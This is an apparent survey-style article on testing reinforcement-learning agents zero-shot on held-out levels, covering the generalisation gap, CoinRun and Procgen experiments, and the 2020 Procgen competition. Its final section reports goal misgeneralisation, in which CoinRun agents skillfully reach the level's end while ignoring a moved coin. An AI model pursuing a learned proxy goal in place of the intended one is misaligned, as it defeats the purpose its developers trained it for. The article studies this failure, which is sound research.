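# Evaluating zero-shot generalisation with held-out scenario suites

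## What a held-out scenario is, and what "unseen" can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the *reward*. An *episode* is a sequence of steps from a starting position to an end, such as one game of Space Invaders. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, sometimes with later rewards discounted. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent has observed. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average return. Chance has a large effect on training, so repeating it from scratch produces a different policy each time. Each independent repetition is a *training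 run*.

A held-out scenario suite is a set of test situations that the agent never trained on. A *scenario* is one situation in which an agent runs and receives a score, such as a maze with its walls and goal, a stretch of rough ground, or a game with a particular set of other players. For games, mazes and terrain, the usual word is *level*. The test is *zero-shot* if the policy gets no further training on the test scenarios. Transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually allow the agent several episodes to adjust to the new setting, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A zero-shot policy may still adjust within a single test episode. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explicitly allow policies with a memory, which can infer during an episode what kind of environment they are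 in.

### Why a score on the training environment is not enough

For a long time, reinforcement learning researchers trained an agent in an environment and reported its return in that same environment, with no separate test. The Arcade Learning Environment, a platform on which programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games, became the field's most popular benchmark under this practice. In its original version, the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome, so an agent could do well by replaying a good sequence without using the screen.

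In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed that an algorithm can score well by replaying stored actions. Their algorithm, the Brute, stores the sequences it has tried and follows the best one so far. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 of DQN, a well-known method that learns from the screen with a neural network. They then introduced "sticky actions", which gave the game a one-in-four chance at every time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute dropped to 308 points, while DQN still scored 3,123.

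Sticky actions detect an agent that has memorised button presses, but an agent can also memorise places. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, then tested them on separate mazes. The best agents reached the optimal reward on their training mazes in every condition, but their test rewards differed enormously, and those trained on only ten mazes did badly on every type of maze. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes. At the highest setting, each reward had a 50% chance of being flipped, so only memorising the particular maze could help. Agents with small training sets still came close to the maximum reward.

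Zhang and colleagues also tried sticky actions and random starting positions, and found that neither reliably prevents or reveals this kind of memorising. An agent that remembers where the good objects are in a maze can still walk to them after a stray step.

A subtler failure is when the agent learns something general but wrong. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so the paddle's position is nearly as good a guide as the ball itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games, mostly in ways that make them easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. The researchers compared agents with human players, who practised on the original game and then played one variation. People did better on 13 of 15 altered games.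 IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents in the comparison, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Results on the original games alone could not have distinguished these agents from ones that had learned to play properly.

People who design learning algorithms can fool themselves in the same way. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defines *evaluation overfitting* as an algorithm doing well in a test without doing well in the range of conditions the test is supposed to represent. The paper distinguishes data overfitting, where the policy fits its training data too closely, from environment overfitting, where the learning algorithm fits the test environment too closely because its designer kept adjusting it there. Its extreme example uses Mountain Car, a classic exercise in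 which an underpowered car must get out of a valley. An "algorithm" that already contains the optimal policy will beat every rival that actually learns.

Their remedy was to draw many environments from a distribution, so that no designer could know in advance which ones an agent would face. They thought data overfitting was typically not a concern in reinforcement learning, since a simulator can supply unlimited fresh data. The maze experiments contradicted this view, because the fresh episodes all took place in the same ten mazes.

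### Contexts, training sets and test sets

To say precisely what it means for two scenarios to be versions of the same thing, the field uses the *contextual Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. The contextual version adds a *context* $c$: the seed, identifier or list of parameters that determines the scenario. In slightly simplified notation, Kirk and colleagues write the whole as

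$$M = (S, A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s_0 \mid c), p(c)).$$

Here $C$ is the set of all contexts, and $p(c)$ is the probability of drawing each one. $O$ is the set of observations, and the function $\phi$ maps a state and a context to what the agent observes. The distribution of starting states in a given context is $p(s_0 \mid c)$. The environment draws $c$ at the start of each episode and keeps it constant throughout. Contexts can differ in starting position, physics, goal or on-screen colours, but they all share the same set of available actions. Fixing one value of $c$ leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, which is a single scenario.

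The survey's definition of context excludes chance events inside an episode, so sticky actions make a scenario noisier without adding a new one.

An agent may be unable to succeed if it can't observe the context. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy example in which the context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward only when the two differ. If the context is hidden, the agent can't do better than guess, however long it trains. Biedenkapp also objects to the assumption that context stays fixed during an episode. A robot's battery, for example, runs down partly because of the robot's own choices, and the standard definition doesn't account well for this. The objection matters less for held-out suites, because their designers normally choose what to vary before the episode starts.

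With contexts in hand, a held-out test comes down to a choice of two sets, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. Write $R(\pi, C)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$ over the contexts in a set $C$. The agent may learn only from $C_{\text{train}}$, and the zero-shot objective is to make

$$J(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

as large as possible. The survey's definition lets the two sets overlap and lets them come from different distributions. Others are stricter: Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, require two sets with no member in common, both drawn from one distribution.

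### The generalisation gap

Papers often report a second quantity next to the test return, the *generalisation gap*:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

A large gap between training and test returns suggests that the policy has learned things that hold only in its training scenarios. A small gap is much harder to interpret. Suppose three policies play a game with a maximum return of 10. The first averages 9 on the training levels and 6 on the test levels, a gap of 3. The second averages 5 on both, and the third, which presses buttons at random, averages 1 on both, so both have a gap of zero. Ranking the policies by gap would put the random policy in a tie for first and the policy with the best test return last.

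Kirk and colleagues also point out that the generalisation gap can shrink without any improvement in the policy if the test levels happen to be easier, and that its size means little if the training and test sets use different reward scales. They advise researchers to judge policies by test return and use the gap as a supplement, for instance to break a tie. The gap can also matter to someone who would accept lower average performance for assurance that a policy will do about as well in use as it did in training. Whiteson and colleagues had earlier noted that averages over scenarios also depend on reward scale, so multiplying the rewards in a few environments by a thousand can reverse the ranking of two agents. They proposed counting how often one agent outscores the other in the same environment instead.

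A gap near zero may not show that a policy generalises, even if the policy is capable. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared language models after two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, left a large gap by the paper's own measure. Reinforcement learning left almost none, and the models clearly outperformed the untrained baseline, so they had learned something. The paper suggests that existing test sets probably share too much structure with the training data for "unseen" to be a demanding standard. If so, the near-zero gap is partly due to the choice of test items.

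### Levels from a generator

The easiest way to get many scenarios is *procedural generation*, in which an algorithm builds each level from a random number, the *level seed*. In a purely procedural environment, researchers can set only the seed. The levels from seeds 17 and 18 aren't necessarily more alike than those from any other pair, so the set of contexts has no structure to exploit, and the only real choice is how many seeds to train on. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols by this number.

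At one extreme, the agent trains on a single level and is tested on the generator's whole range. The survey found no purely procedural benchmark that does this, probably because it is too hard. A middle option is to train on a small set of levels, such as the 200 in the game benchmark Procgen, and again test on the whole range. This test can detect an agent that has memorised its training levels and fails on others.

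The remaining protocol reverses this by training the agent on all but a few seeds and testing it on those few. It is common in environments whose makers were not mainly studying generalisation, such as the grid worlds of MiniGrid. A good score cannot come from memorising the exact test levels. But training covers the generator's range so densely that a test level is likely to be new only in its arrangement. Differences in score therefore mostly reflect how well each agent learned the training task. Kirk and colleagues still want this protocol to become the default throughout reinforcement learning, arguing that it improves on testing in the training environment.

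The survey's main criticism is of purely procedural benchmarks. Suppose an agent clears its training levels but fails on a third of the new ones. The new levels may have wider gaps, more enemies, unfamiliar backgrounds or all of these, and researchers can't use the seed to change one while holding the others fixed. They can measure overall generalisation, but they can't find out which part of it is failing without labelling levels by hand or reworking the generator. The survey recommends combining procedural generation, for variety, with direct control over the properties of interest. Obstacle Tower, for example, generates its floor plans but lets researchers set the visual style.

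The norm is still to run agents on many unseen environments and count successes, according to *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), which objects to the resources this takes. Of the 55 environments in the 2021 survey, 42 vary the starting state, which includes the layout, and only 19 vary the dynamics, because moving objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

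### Inside the trained range, across it and beyond it

When researchers can set each property of a scenario directly, a scenario can be unseen in several ways. A property that can differ between scenarios is called a *factor of variation*. The survey's example has two, friction and gravity. In each training context, one factor takes a value between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, the training contexts form two lines that meet at a corner. The test contexts fall into three groups.

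| Friction | Gravity | Kind of test | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation | Lies on one of the two trained lines |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Combinatorial interpolation | Both values occurred in training, never together |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation | Both values occurred in training, never together |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation | Friction is below anything in training |
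| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation | Both values are above anything in training |

Kirk and colleagues also describe the middle group as the points inside the convex hull of the training set (the smallest shape without dents that contains it), but this does not fit their own example. The hull of these two lines is the triangle where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, and both combinations in the table fall outside it. It is better to define the group as combinations of values that occurred separately but never together.

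Such combinations can be hard because the factors can interact. A block sliding on flat ground slows down at a rate proportional to friction times gravity. In training, that product never fell below 0.5. At the test point where both equal 0.5, it is 0.25, half the lowest value in training. The test recombines familiar values of friction and gravity, but it extrapolates in their product, which governs braking. Whether a test is labelled recombination or extrapolation therefore depends on which quantities its designer chose to list.

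Whether a scenario is unseen also depends on what the agent observes. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) split context into behavioural rules, such as what each action does, and physical layout. They kept the rules fixed and varied the layout. Their agents learned a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to, in one of four rooms. The researchers then measured the model's errors in the other three rooms without further learning. When the model received the agent's coordinates, its errors grew in the new rooms, especially far from the trained range. When it received distances to nearby obstacles instead, its errors stayed much more stable. A new room puts the coordinates outside the trained range even if movement works as before. Mesbah and Wu treat the distance version as an optimistic case because they designed it to be insensitive to a change of place. They also measured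 prediction error, not return.

Some factors, such as colour scheme, have no order, so a new value cannot lie inside or outside the range of old ones as a new friction value can. Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to increase in this order: interpolation along an ordered factor, new combinations that involve an unordered factor, extrapolation along an ordered factor, and wholly new values of an unordered factor. They base this ranking on reasoning rather than measurement.

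Recent papers use these distinctions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses separate sets of contexts for training, interpolation and extrapolation. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes a robot benchmark with four increasingly difficult conditions: a new object in a familiar environment, a new environment for a familiar task, a new task in a familiar environment, and a new combination of task and environment.

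A scenario can also be absent from the training set yet contain nothing new. For example, an agent might navigate four rooms joined by doorways, with a context that consists of its starting square, the goal and the positions of the doorways. If a test context changes only the starting square, the agent could have walked onto that square during training. Weltevrede and colleagues would class this context as *reachable*, and exploring more during training is an obvious way to do better on it. If the doorways move, no behaviour in training could have produced the situation, and the context is *unreachable*.

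They illustrate the harder case with a small cross-shaped world that has the goal at its centre. In each of four training contexts, the agent starts at a different tip, against a different background colour. An agent that practises only the shortest routes can pick its direction from the colour alone, so a white background at test time gives it no cue for which way to go. If it also practises from the other tips in each context, the link between colour and direction disappears. The training contexts are the same in both cases, so listing them is not enough to determine how unfamiliar a test will be to a particular agent.

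### What is fixed, what is varied, what is judged

Interpreting a held-out score requires knowing what the designers kept the same between training and test. A policy can rely on any regularity that both sets share without lowering its test score. No number of new Pong games would have exposed the agents that followed the opponent's paddle, because that paddle followed the ball in every game.

The next step is to establish what the evaluators varied and over what range, since the score is evidence only about those changes. If a heating controller trains with a target of 22 °C and the test sets the target to 18 °C, only the reward has changed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* classes this as task generalisation. A good result would give no reason to expect the controller to work in a draughtier building, where the dynamics would be different.

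An evaluation may test a policy, a learning algorithm or a contest entry. To test a policy, it is enough to run it on the suite. A learning algorithm produces policies, so testing it requires several training runs, and the scenarios have to be new to the designer as well as to the agent. Machado and colleagues recommend that designers choose an algorithm's settings on one group of Atari games and report results on another. The agent still trains on each reported game, so although the games are held out from the designer, the results are not zero-shot scores for any policy.

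Whiteson and colleagues give an example where only a test of this second kind could show an algorithm's merit. They compared three versions of a learner that divides the range of its sensor readings into cells. One version adjusted the range as readings came in, one used a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and one received the correct range in advance. They tuned each version on 25 environments and tested it on 100 others, where it learned afresh each time. The adaptive version clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched the one given the correct range. It would have had no advantage in a single environment, because the designer could have found the right range by experiment and set it by hand. They admit that they built the comparison to favour adaptation.

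A contest entry can contain anything the entrants know about the test, learned or written by hand, so rules about access matter more in contests than elsewhere. Whiteson and colleagues describe two arrangements. In an open one, entrants know the distribution of environments and may sample from it freely, but they cannot know which environments the final test will draw. This works if the distribution is the target. If it only approximates the target, an entry can fit the approximation and fail in the conditions that matter. In a secret arrangement, entrants practise on a fixed set of environments and the distribution stays hidden. This also protects against entries that fit the approximation, but a neutral party has to run the test, and the distribution has to stay secret for as long as people want to compare results. Whiteson and colleagues concluded that secret suites suit one-off competitions,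 and that comparisons over several years would have to use open ones.

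## CoinRun and Procgen: new levels from the same generator

In the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games of the 1990s, the player runs and jumps through long levels, mostly from left to right. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) took 58 levels from three Sonic games with very similar rules and controls, and held out 11 of them for testing. Each game is divided into zones with their own artwork and objects, and most zones contain several levels. The researchers picked zones at random and held out one level from each, so the test levels mostly had familiar objects in new layouts.

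The test was not zero-shot, because agents could keep learning for a million time steps on each test level, or about 18 hours of play according to OpenAI's *Retro Contest*. Their score was the average over every episode in that period. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed. Four people who had practised on the training levels for two hours played each test level for an hour and averaged 7,438 points.

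The agents did much worse. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm, averaged 1,489 when it started from scratch on each test level and 3,128 when it had first learned on the 47 training levels. Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, averaged 2,749 from scratch and 2,969 after learning on the same training levels. The training levels clearly helped PPO, but even then it scored only slightly higher than Rainbow did from scratch.

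With only 11 test levels, a single level could decide a comparison. With the head start, PPO beat Rainbow by 159 points on average, but it led by 2,662 points in Green Hill Zone. Without that level, Rainbow averages 2,655 and PPO 2,564. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) later wrote in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents struggled to generalise from the benchmark's few training levels and that progress was hard to measure.

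### CoinRun

A level generator can supply enough levels for both training and testing. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote one for CoinRun, a simple game in the style of Sonic. The generator first uses the level seed to draw a difficulty between 1 and 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

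The rest of the game stays the same. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Collecting the coin earns a fixed reward, and nothing else is rewarded. An episode ends when the character collects the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 time steps. The designers kept the game easy enough for existing algorithms to learn a near-optimal policy for all levels, given enough training levels and enough training. A poor test score is therefore unlikely to mean that the game is too difficult.

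The main experiment compared zero-shot performance across nine training conditions. Eight used training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth gave the agent a new random level in every episode. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million time steps. The researchers ran each condition five times, generating new training sets each time, and measured each data point over 10,000 episodes.

They did all this with two neural networks: a small one with three convolutional layers, which DQN had used for Atari games, and a deeper one from the IMPALA system. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for six of the nine sizes.

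| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the small network, Cobbe and colleagues saw substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and a noticeable gap between training and test scores even at 16,000. The gap shrank from 32.7 percentage points at 100 levels to 1.7 at 16,000. About a third of this reduction came from the training score falling, and the rest from the test score rising. With the IMPALA network, the training score hardly changed, so nearly all the reduction came from better play on new levels.

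The agents had plenty of opportunity to memorise. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge*, a plain-language account of the work, puts the average episode at 100 time steps, which makes about 2.5 million episodes per training run. An agent with 100 levels would have played each one roughly 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels would have played each about 160 times. (OpenAI's own estimate, "thousands to millions of times", is too high.)

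The number of training levels an agent needs to generalise depends on the generator as well as the network. The researchers repeated the experiment with RandomMazes, in which an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings has to find the goal of a maze. With 16,000 training mazes, agents solved 99.2% of the training mazes but 87.5% of new ones. The gap had disappeared by 128,000 training mazes.

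Cobbe and colleagues also fixed the training set at 500 CoinRun levels and used the test score to compare ways of reducing overfitting. Several techniques from supervised learning helped, including a penalty on large network weights and covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more, although those training runs were twice as long as most others. In Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments, by contrast, sticky actions had often failed to prevent memorisation. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of randomness to vary widely between environments.

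### Procgen: sixteen generators

One game is a narrow basis for conclusions about learning algorithms. The following year, Cobbe and colleagues released Procgen, a set of sixteen games, including CoinRun, each with its own level generator. Each generator chooses the backgrounds and artwork, as well as features particular to its game, such as the size of a maze (from 3×3 to 25×25), the number of lanes of traffic to cross or the health of an enemy spaceship. The rules and goal of each game stay fixed. All sixteen games use the same set of 15 actions and the same image size, 64×64 pixels.

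Each game has an easy and a hard setting. For tests of generalisation, the designers recommended training on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, or on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, and then testing on the generator's full range. To average over games with different scoring, they normalised the return $R$ in each game:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

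$R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy trained with the screen blanked out, and $R_{\max}$ is the best attainable return or an estimate of it. In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10, so even a blind policy reaches the coin about half the time. An agent that solves 80% of the levels has a return of 8 and a normalised score of 0.6.

The designers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each. In almost every game the agents strongly overfitted the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The designers recommend 500 levels, which is near the point where generalisation begins to take effect, as a compromise, because training every new method on every set size would take too much computation. In some games the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agents did badly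 on both training and test levels.

Another experiment imitated the way Atari games present their levels. The agent always began on the same first level and moved on to the next when it succeeded, and any failure ended the episode. Agents rarely got beyond the twentieth level, but in most games they became competent on the first several, and their training curves looked like steady progress. When Cobbe and colleagues drew the levels in random order and changed nothing else, the agents' scores collapsed. They concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the generator's levels in general.

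### Why more levels can raise the training score

In many of the Procgen games, the training score rose once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning it usually falls as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. The same rise had happened in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over the level. With 100 training levels, agents averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.4 and the test score rose to 8.9. With 409,600 levels, both were 15.2.

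Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an *implicit curriculum*. A generator produces both easy and hard levels, and an agent can learn skills on the easy levels that help it on the hard ones. If the training set is large enough for the agent to learn skills that transfer between levels, those skills also raise its score on the training levels.

They also point to exploration. On some levels, an untrained agent will almost never find any reward. To demonstrate this, they picked one difficult level by hand in each of eight games and trained PPO on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the average return was zero in all eight. A more varied training set is likely to include levels where an untrained agent succeeds by accident. Because the researchers chose these levels for their difficulty, the experiment shows that hard exploration can prevent learning altogether, but not how much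 it contributes to the ordinary curves.

Training scores can rise as training levels are added, which is another reason to look at the test return before the generalisation gap. In CoinRun-Platforms, agents trained on 25,600 levels scored 12.2 on both training and test levels, so the gap was already about zero. With 409,600 training levels, the test score was almost a quarter higher and the gap was still about zero.

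### The 2020 competition and its hidden games

The organisers of a Procgen competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference wrote four more games, caterpillar, gemjourney, hovercraft and safezone, which entrants never saw, to guard against algorithms tuned to the sixteen public ones. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure.

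Entrants submitted training code and could not include trained networks. For each game, hidden or public, the organisers used the code to train a policy from scratch for 8 million steps, taking at most two hours on one graphics processor. They then tested the policy on 1,000 randomly drawn levels of the same game. Training was limited to 200 levels in the generalisation track, but the sample-efficiency track had no such limit.

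The hidden games therefore tested learning algorithms, because every policy had trained on the game it played. A policy trained on hovercraft, for example, was tested zero-shot only on new hovercraft levels. A good result is evidence that an algorithm and its settings work on an unfamiliar game after fresh training, but not that a trained agent can play a new game without further training.

A team from the Toyota Research Institute won both tracks, with a normalised score of 0.608 for generalisation and 0.768 for sample efficiency. The organisers' PPO baseline scored 0.200 and 0.370. Further down, the two rankings differed considerably, which suggests that learning quickly from unlimited levels and generalising from a few are different strengths. One entrant came second in sample efficiency, with unlimited levels, but eighth in generalisation, with 200. A Microsoft team came seventh in sample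 efficiency and second in generalisation, using ordinary PPO with a penalty on large weights and carefully tuned settings.

The final scores are somewhat inflated, because the organisers took the best of three trials for each track. They also averaged over all twenty games, so the hidden games made up only a fifth of the result, down from half in the earlier rounds.

### Procgen in 2025 and 2026

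Procgen is still in regular use, mostly in easy mode, which takes less compute. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) both train on easy levels 0 to 199. The first tests on the whole easy range, and the second tests only on levels from 200 upwards. The difference matters little in practice, since 200 levels are a tiny share of the range.

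Other departures from the original protocol matter more. *Impoola* (2025) uses 1,000 training levels in hard mode, twice the number Cobbe and colleagues recommended. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each score by PPO's score in the same game, so 1.0 means as good as PPO rather than close to the maximum, as it does on the original scale. "Normalised Procgen scores" from two papers can therefore be on different scales.

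*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) trained PPO on 200 easy levels in each of the sixteen games and reported scores on the original scale. Most agents reached about 0.9 on the training levels. On the test levels, the best version of the standard IMPALA network scored 0.527. The best result overall was 0.674, from a network that averages its image features over the whole picture before choosing an action. That network was also four times the basic width and received images of 112 by 112 pixels instead of Procgen's usual 64 by 64. These scores average only the middle half of the results, so they are not directly comparable with the competition's.

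The sharper image covers the same field of view and adds no information about the rules. Even so, in the widest version of the new network, going from 48 to 112 pixels cut the gap from about 0.3 to 0.23. The improvement was largest in games with small or distant objects. Part of the apparent failure to generalise probably happened because the network could not see objects clearly. The original benchmark could not have shown this, because all its training and test levels had the same coarse images.

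Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with a random policy on the same levels. In Heist, a maze game in which the agent needs keys to reach a gem, the random policy scores 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. After 25 million steps, trained agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on the held-out ones. They had learned a good deal about their 200 training levels, but Keshari could not distinguish their performance on new levels from chance, a result that the generalisation gap of 3.94 does not show by itself.

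Keshari's agents were weaker than usual on several games, partly because training omitted a standard rescaling of rewards. But Keshari reads the original Heist test curve in easy mode as also ending near 2, so the problem predates these agents.

The way an agent chooses its actions also affects the score. An evaluator can either sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on held-out levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. One plausible explanation is that a deterministic agent repeats the same mistake forever, though Keshari did not isolate the cause. In the 2020 competition, one team's agent got stuck in one place if it always took the most probable action and died early if it acted too randomly, so the team settled on a compromise.

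Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them tested on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions randomly for this kind of agent. Nine of those did not explicitly set this in their evaluation code. Removing the randomness from such an agent produces a different policy, which may perform much worse or, as in the game FruitBot, somewhat better.

Some researchers now use the games for purposes other than measuring generalisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports returns on the 200 training levels. *Jasmine* (2025) trains a world model on 50 million CoinRun frames from random play, with a new level seed for every episode. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), a world model learns from recorded play on 200 levels per game, and the agent trains inside that model before being tested on unseen levels. This is still a same-generator test,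 but the agent's score depends on how well the world model reproduces the game as well as on the agent's own learning.

### What a score on new levels supports

A result from CoinRun or Procgen supports a claim about average performance. The small network trained on 500 CoinRun levels solved 70.5% of new ones, so the researchers could conclude that such agents would solve about 70% of further levels from that generator, at the same mix of difficulties. Each agent played 10,000 test episodes, so the random choice of test levels adds an error of only about half a percentage point. Few other held-out tests are that precise.

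The claim applies only to levels from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier work in which Justesen and colleagues trained agents on generated levels of several games and tested them on human-designed levels. Success depended strongly on which generator produced the training levels.

The average also doesn't show why the agents failed the other 29.5% of levels, which is Kirk and colleagues' main objection to purely procedural benchmarks. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) point out in *C-Procgen* that a level's identifier is just a number and that users can't find out what a level contains without going into the source code. The difficulty setting is only a rough guide, since some easy-mode levels are harder than some hard-mode ones.

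Tan and colleagues rewrote the sixteen games to expose more than 200 settings, such as the number of sections in a level or the agent's speed, and to report which values each episode used. An evaluator can then sort failures by setting, or change one setting and keep the others fixed. However, they did not provide a standard test and acknowledge that results will be hard to compare if every study chooses its own values.

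Sorting failures can't reveal how an agent responds to a property that never varies. The coin is at the far right of every CoinRun level, so an agent that looks for the coin and an agent that just runs right can earn the same score.

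## CoinRun with the coin moved: a regularity the test levels shared

Moving the coin can show whether an agent seeks it or just runs right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents with PPO and an IMPALA-style network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun. The coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, in every training level, but at a random reachable spot in the test levels.

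The agents still avoided enemies, cleared obstacles and reached the end of the level. They generally ignored the coin and collected it only if they happened to run into it. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in ten training runs. They call it *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

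Training on more levels of the same kind does not help. On ordinary CoinRun, the IMPALA network's generalisation gap had almost vanished by 16,000 training levels. But Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the moved-coin experiment with almost 100 million training levels, a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, also ran past coins in the middle.

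### Lack of ability or the wrong goal

An agent can miss the coin because it plays badly or because it has not learned to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two outcomes. They counted a *failure of capability* when the agent died or got stuck and reached neither the coin nor the end of the level, using levels like those in training, where the coin is usually at the end. They counted goal misgeneralisation when the agent reached the end of a moved-coin level without the coin. Because the two rates come from different levels, adding them does not give an overall failure rate.

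They then trained more agents with the coin at a random position in up to 20% of the training levels. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels cut the rate of goal misgeneralisation to roughly a third of its original value, and more randomisation reduced it further. Because these agents had seen moved coins in training, their results show how much variety it takes to correct the behaviour, not how agents perform zero-shot when the coin is in an unfamiliar position.

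Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. In one condition, they placed the coin somewhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agents could collect coins anywhere in a level. They set positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin lay 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, and about two-thirds of the training levels had it short of the end. No training level had a coin before the 80% mark, so the agents were extrapolating to new coin positions. The results are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

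Two per cent is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze-like grid worlds and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and a proxy goal required different behaviour. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents kept pursuing the proxy goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third.

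They also proved a theorem that explains why a small share may not be enough. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the two goals conflict in a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each conflicting level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. Real training stops short of the best policy, say when the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can therefore stop at a policy with the wrong goal, though the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

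### What the agents were pursuing

The CoinRun agents might have learned to run right, or they might have learned to head for the end wall, since the coin had always been next to it. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent that had learned to go to the wall should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on through it, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach a particular place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation, instead describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location.

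PPO also trains a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images it did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. The two parts of the agent trained on the same levels but learned different substitutes for the coin.

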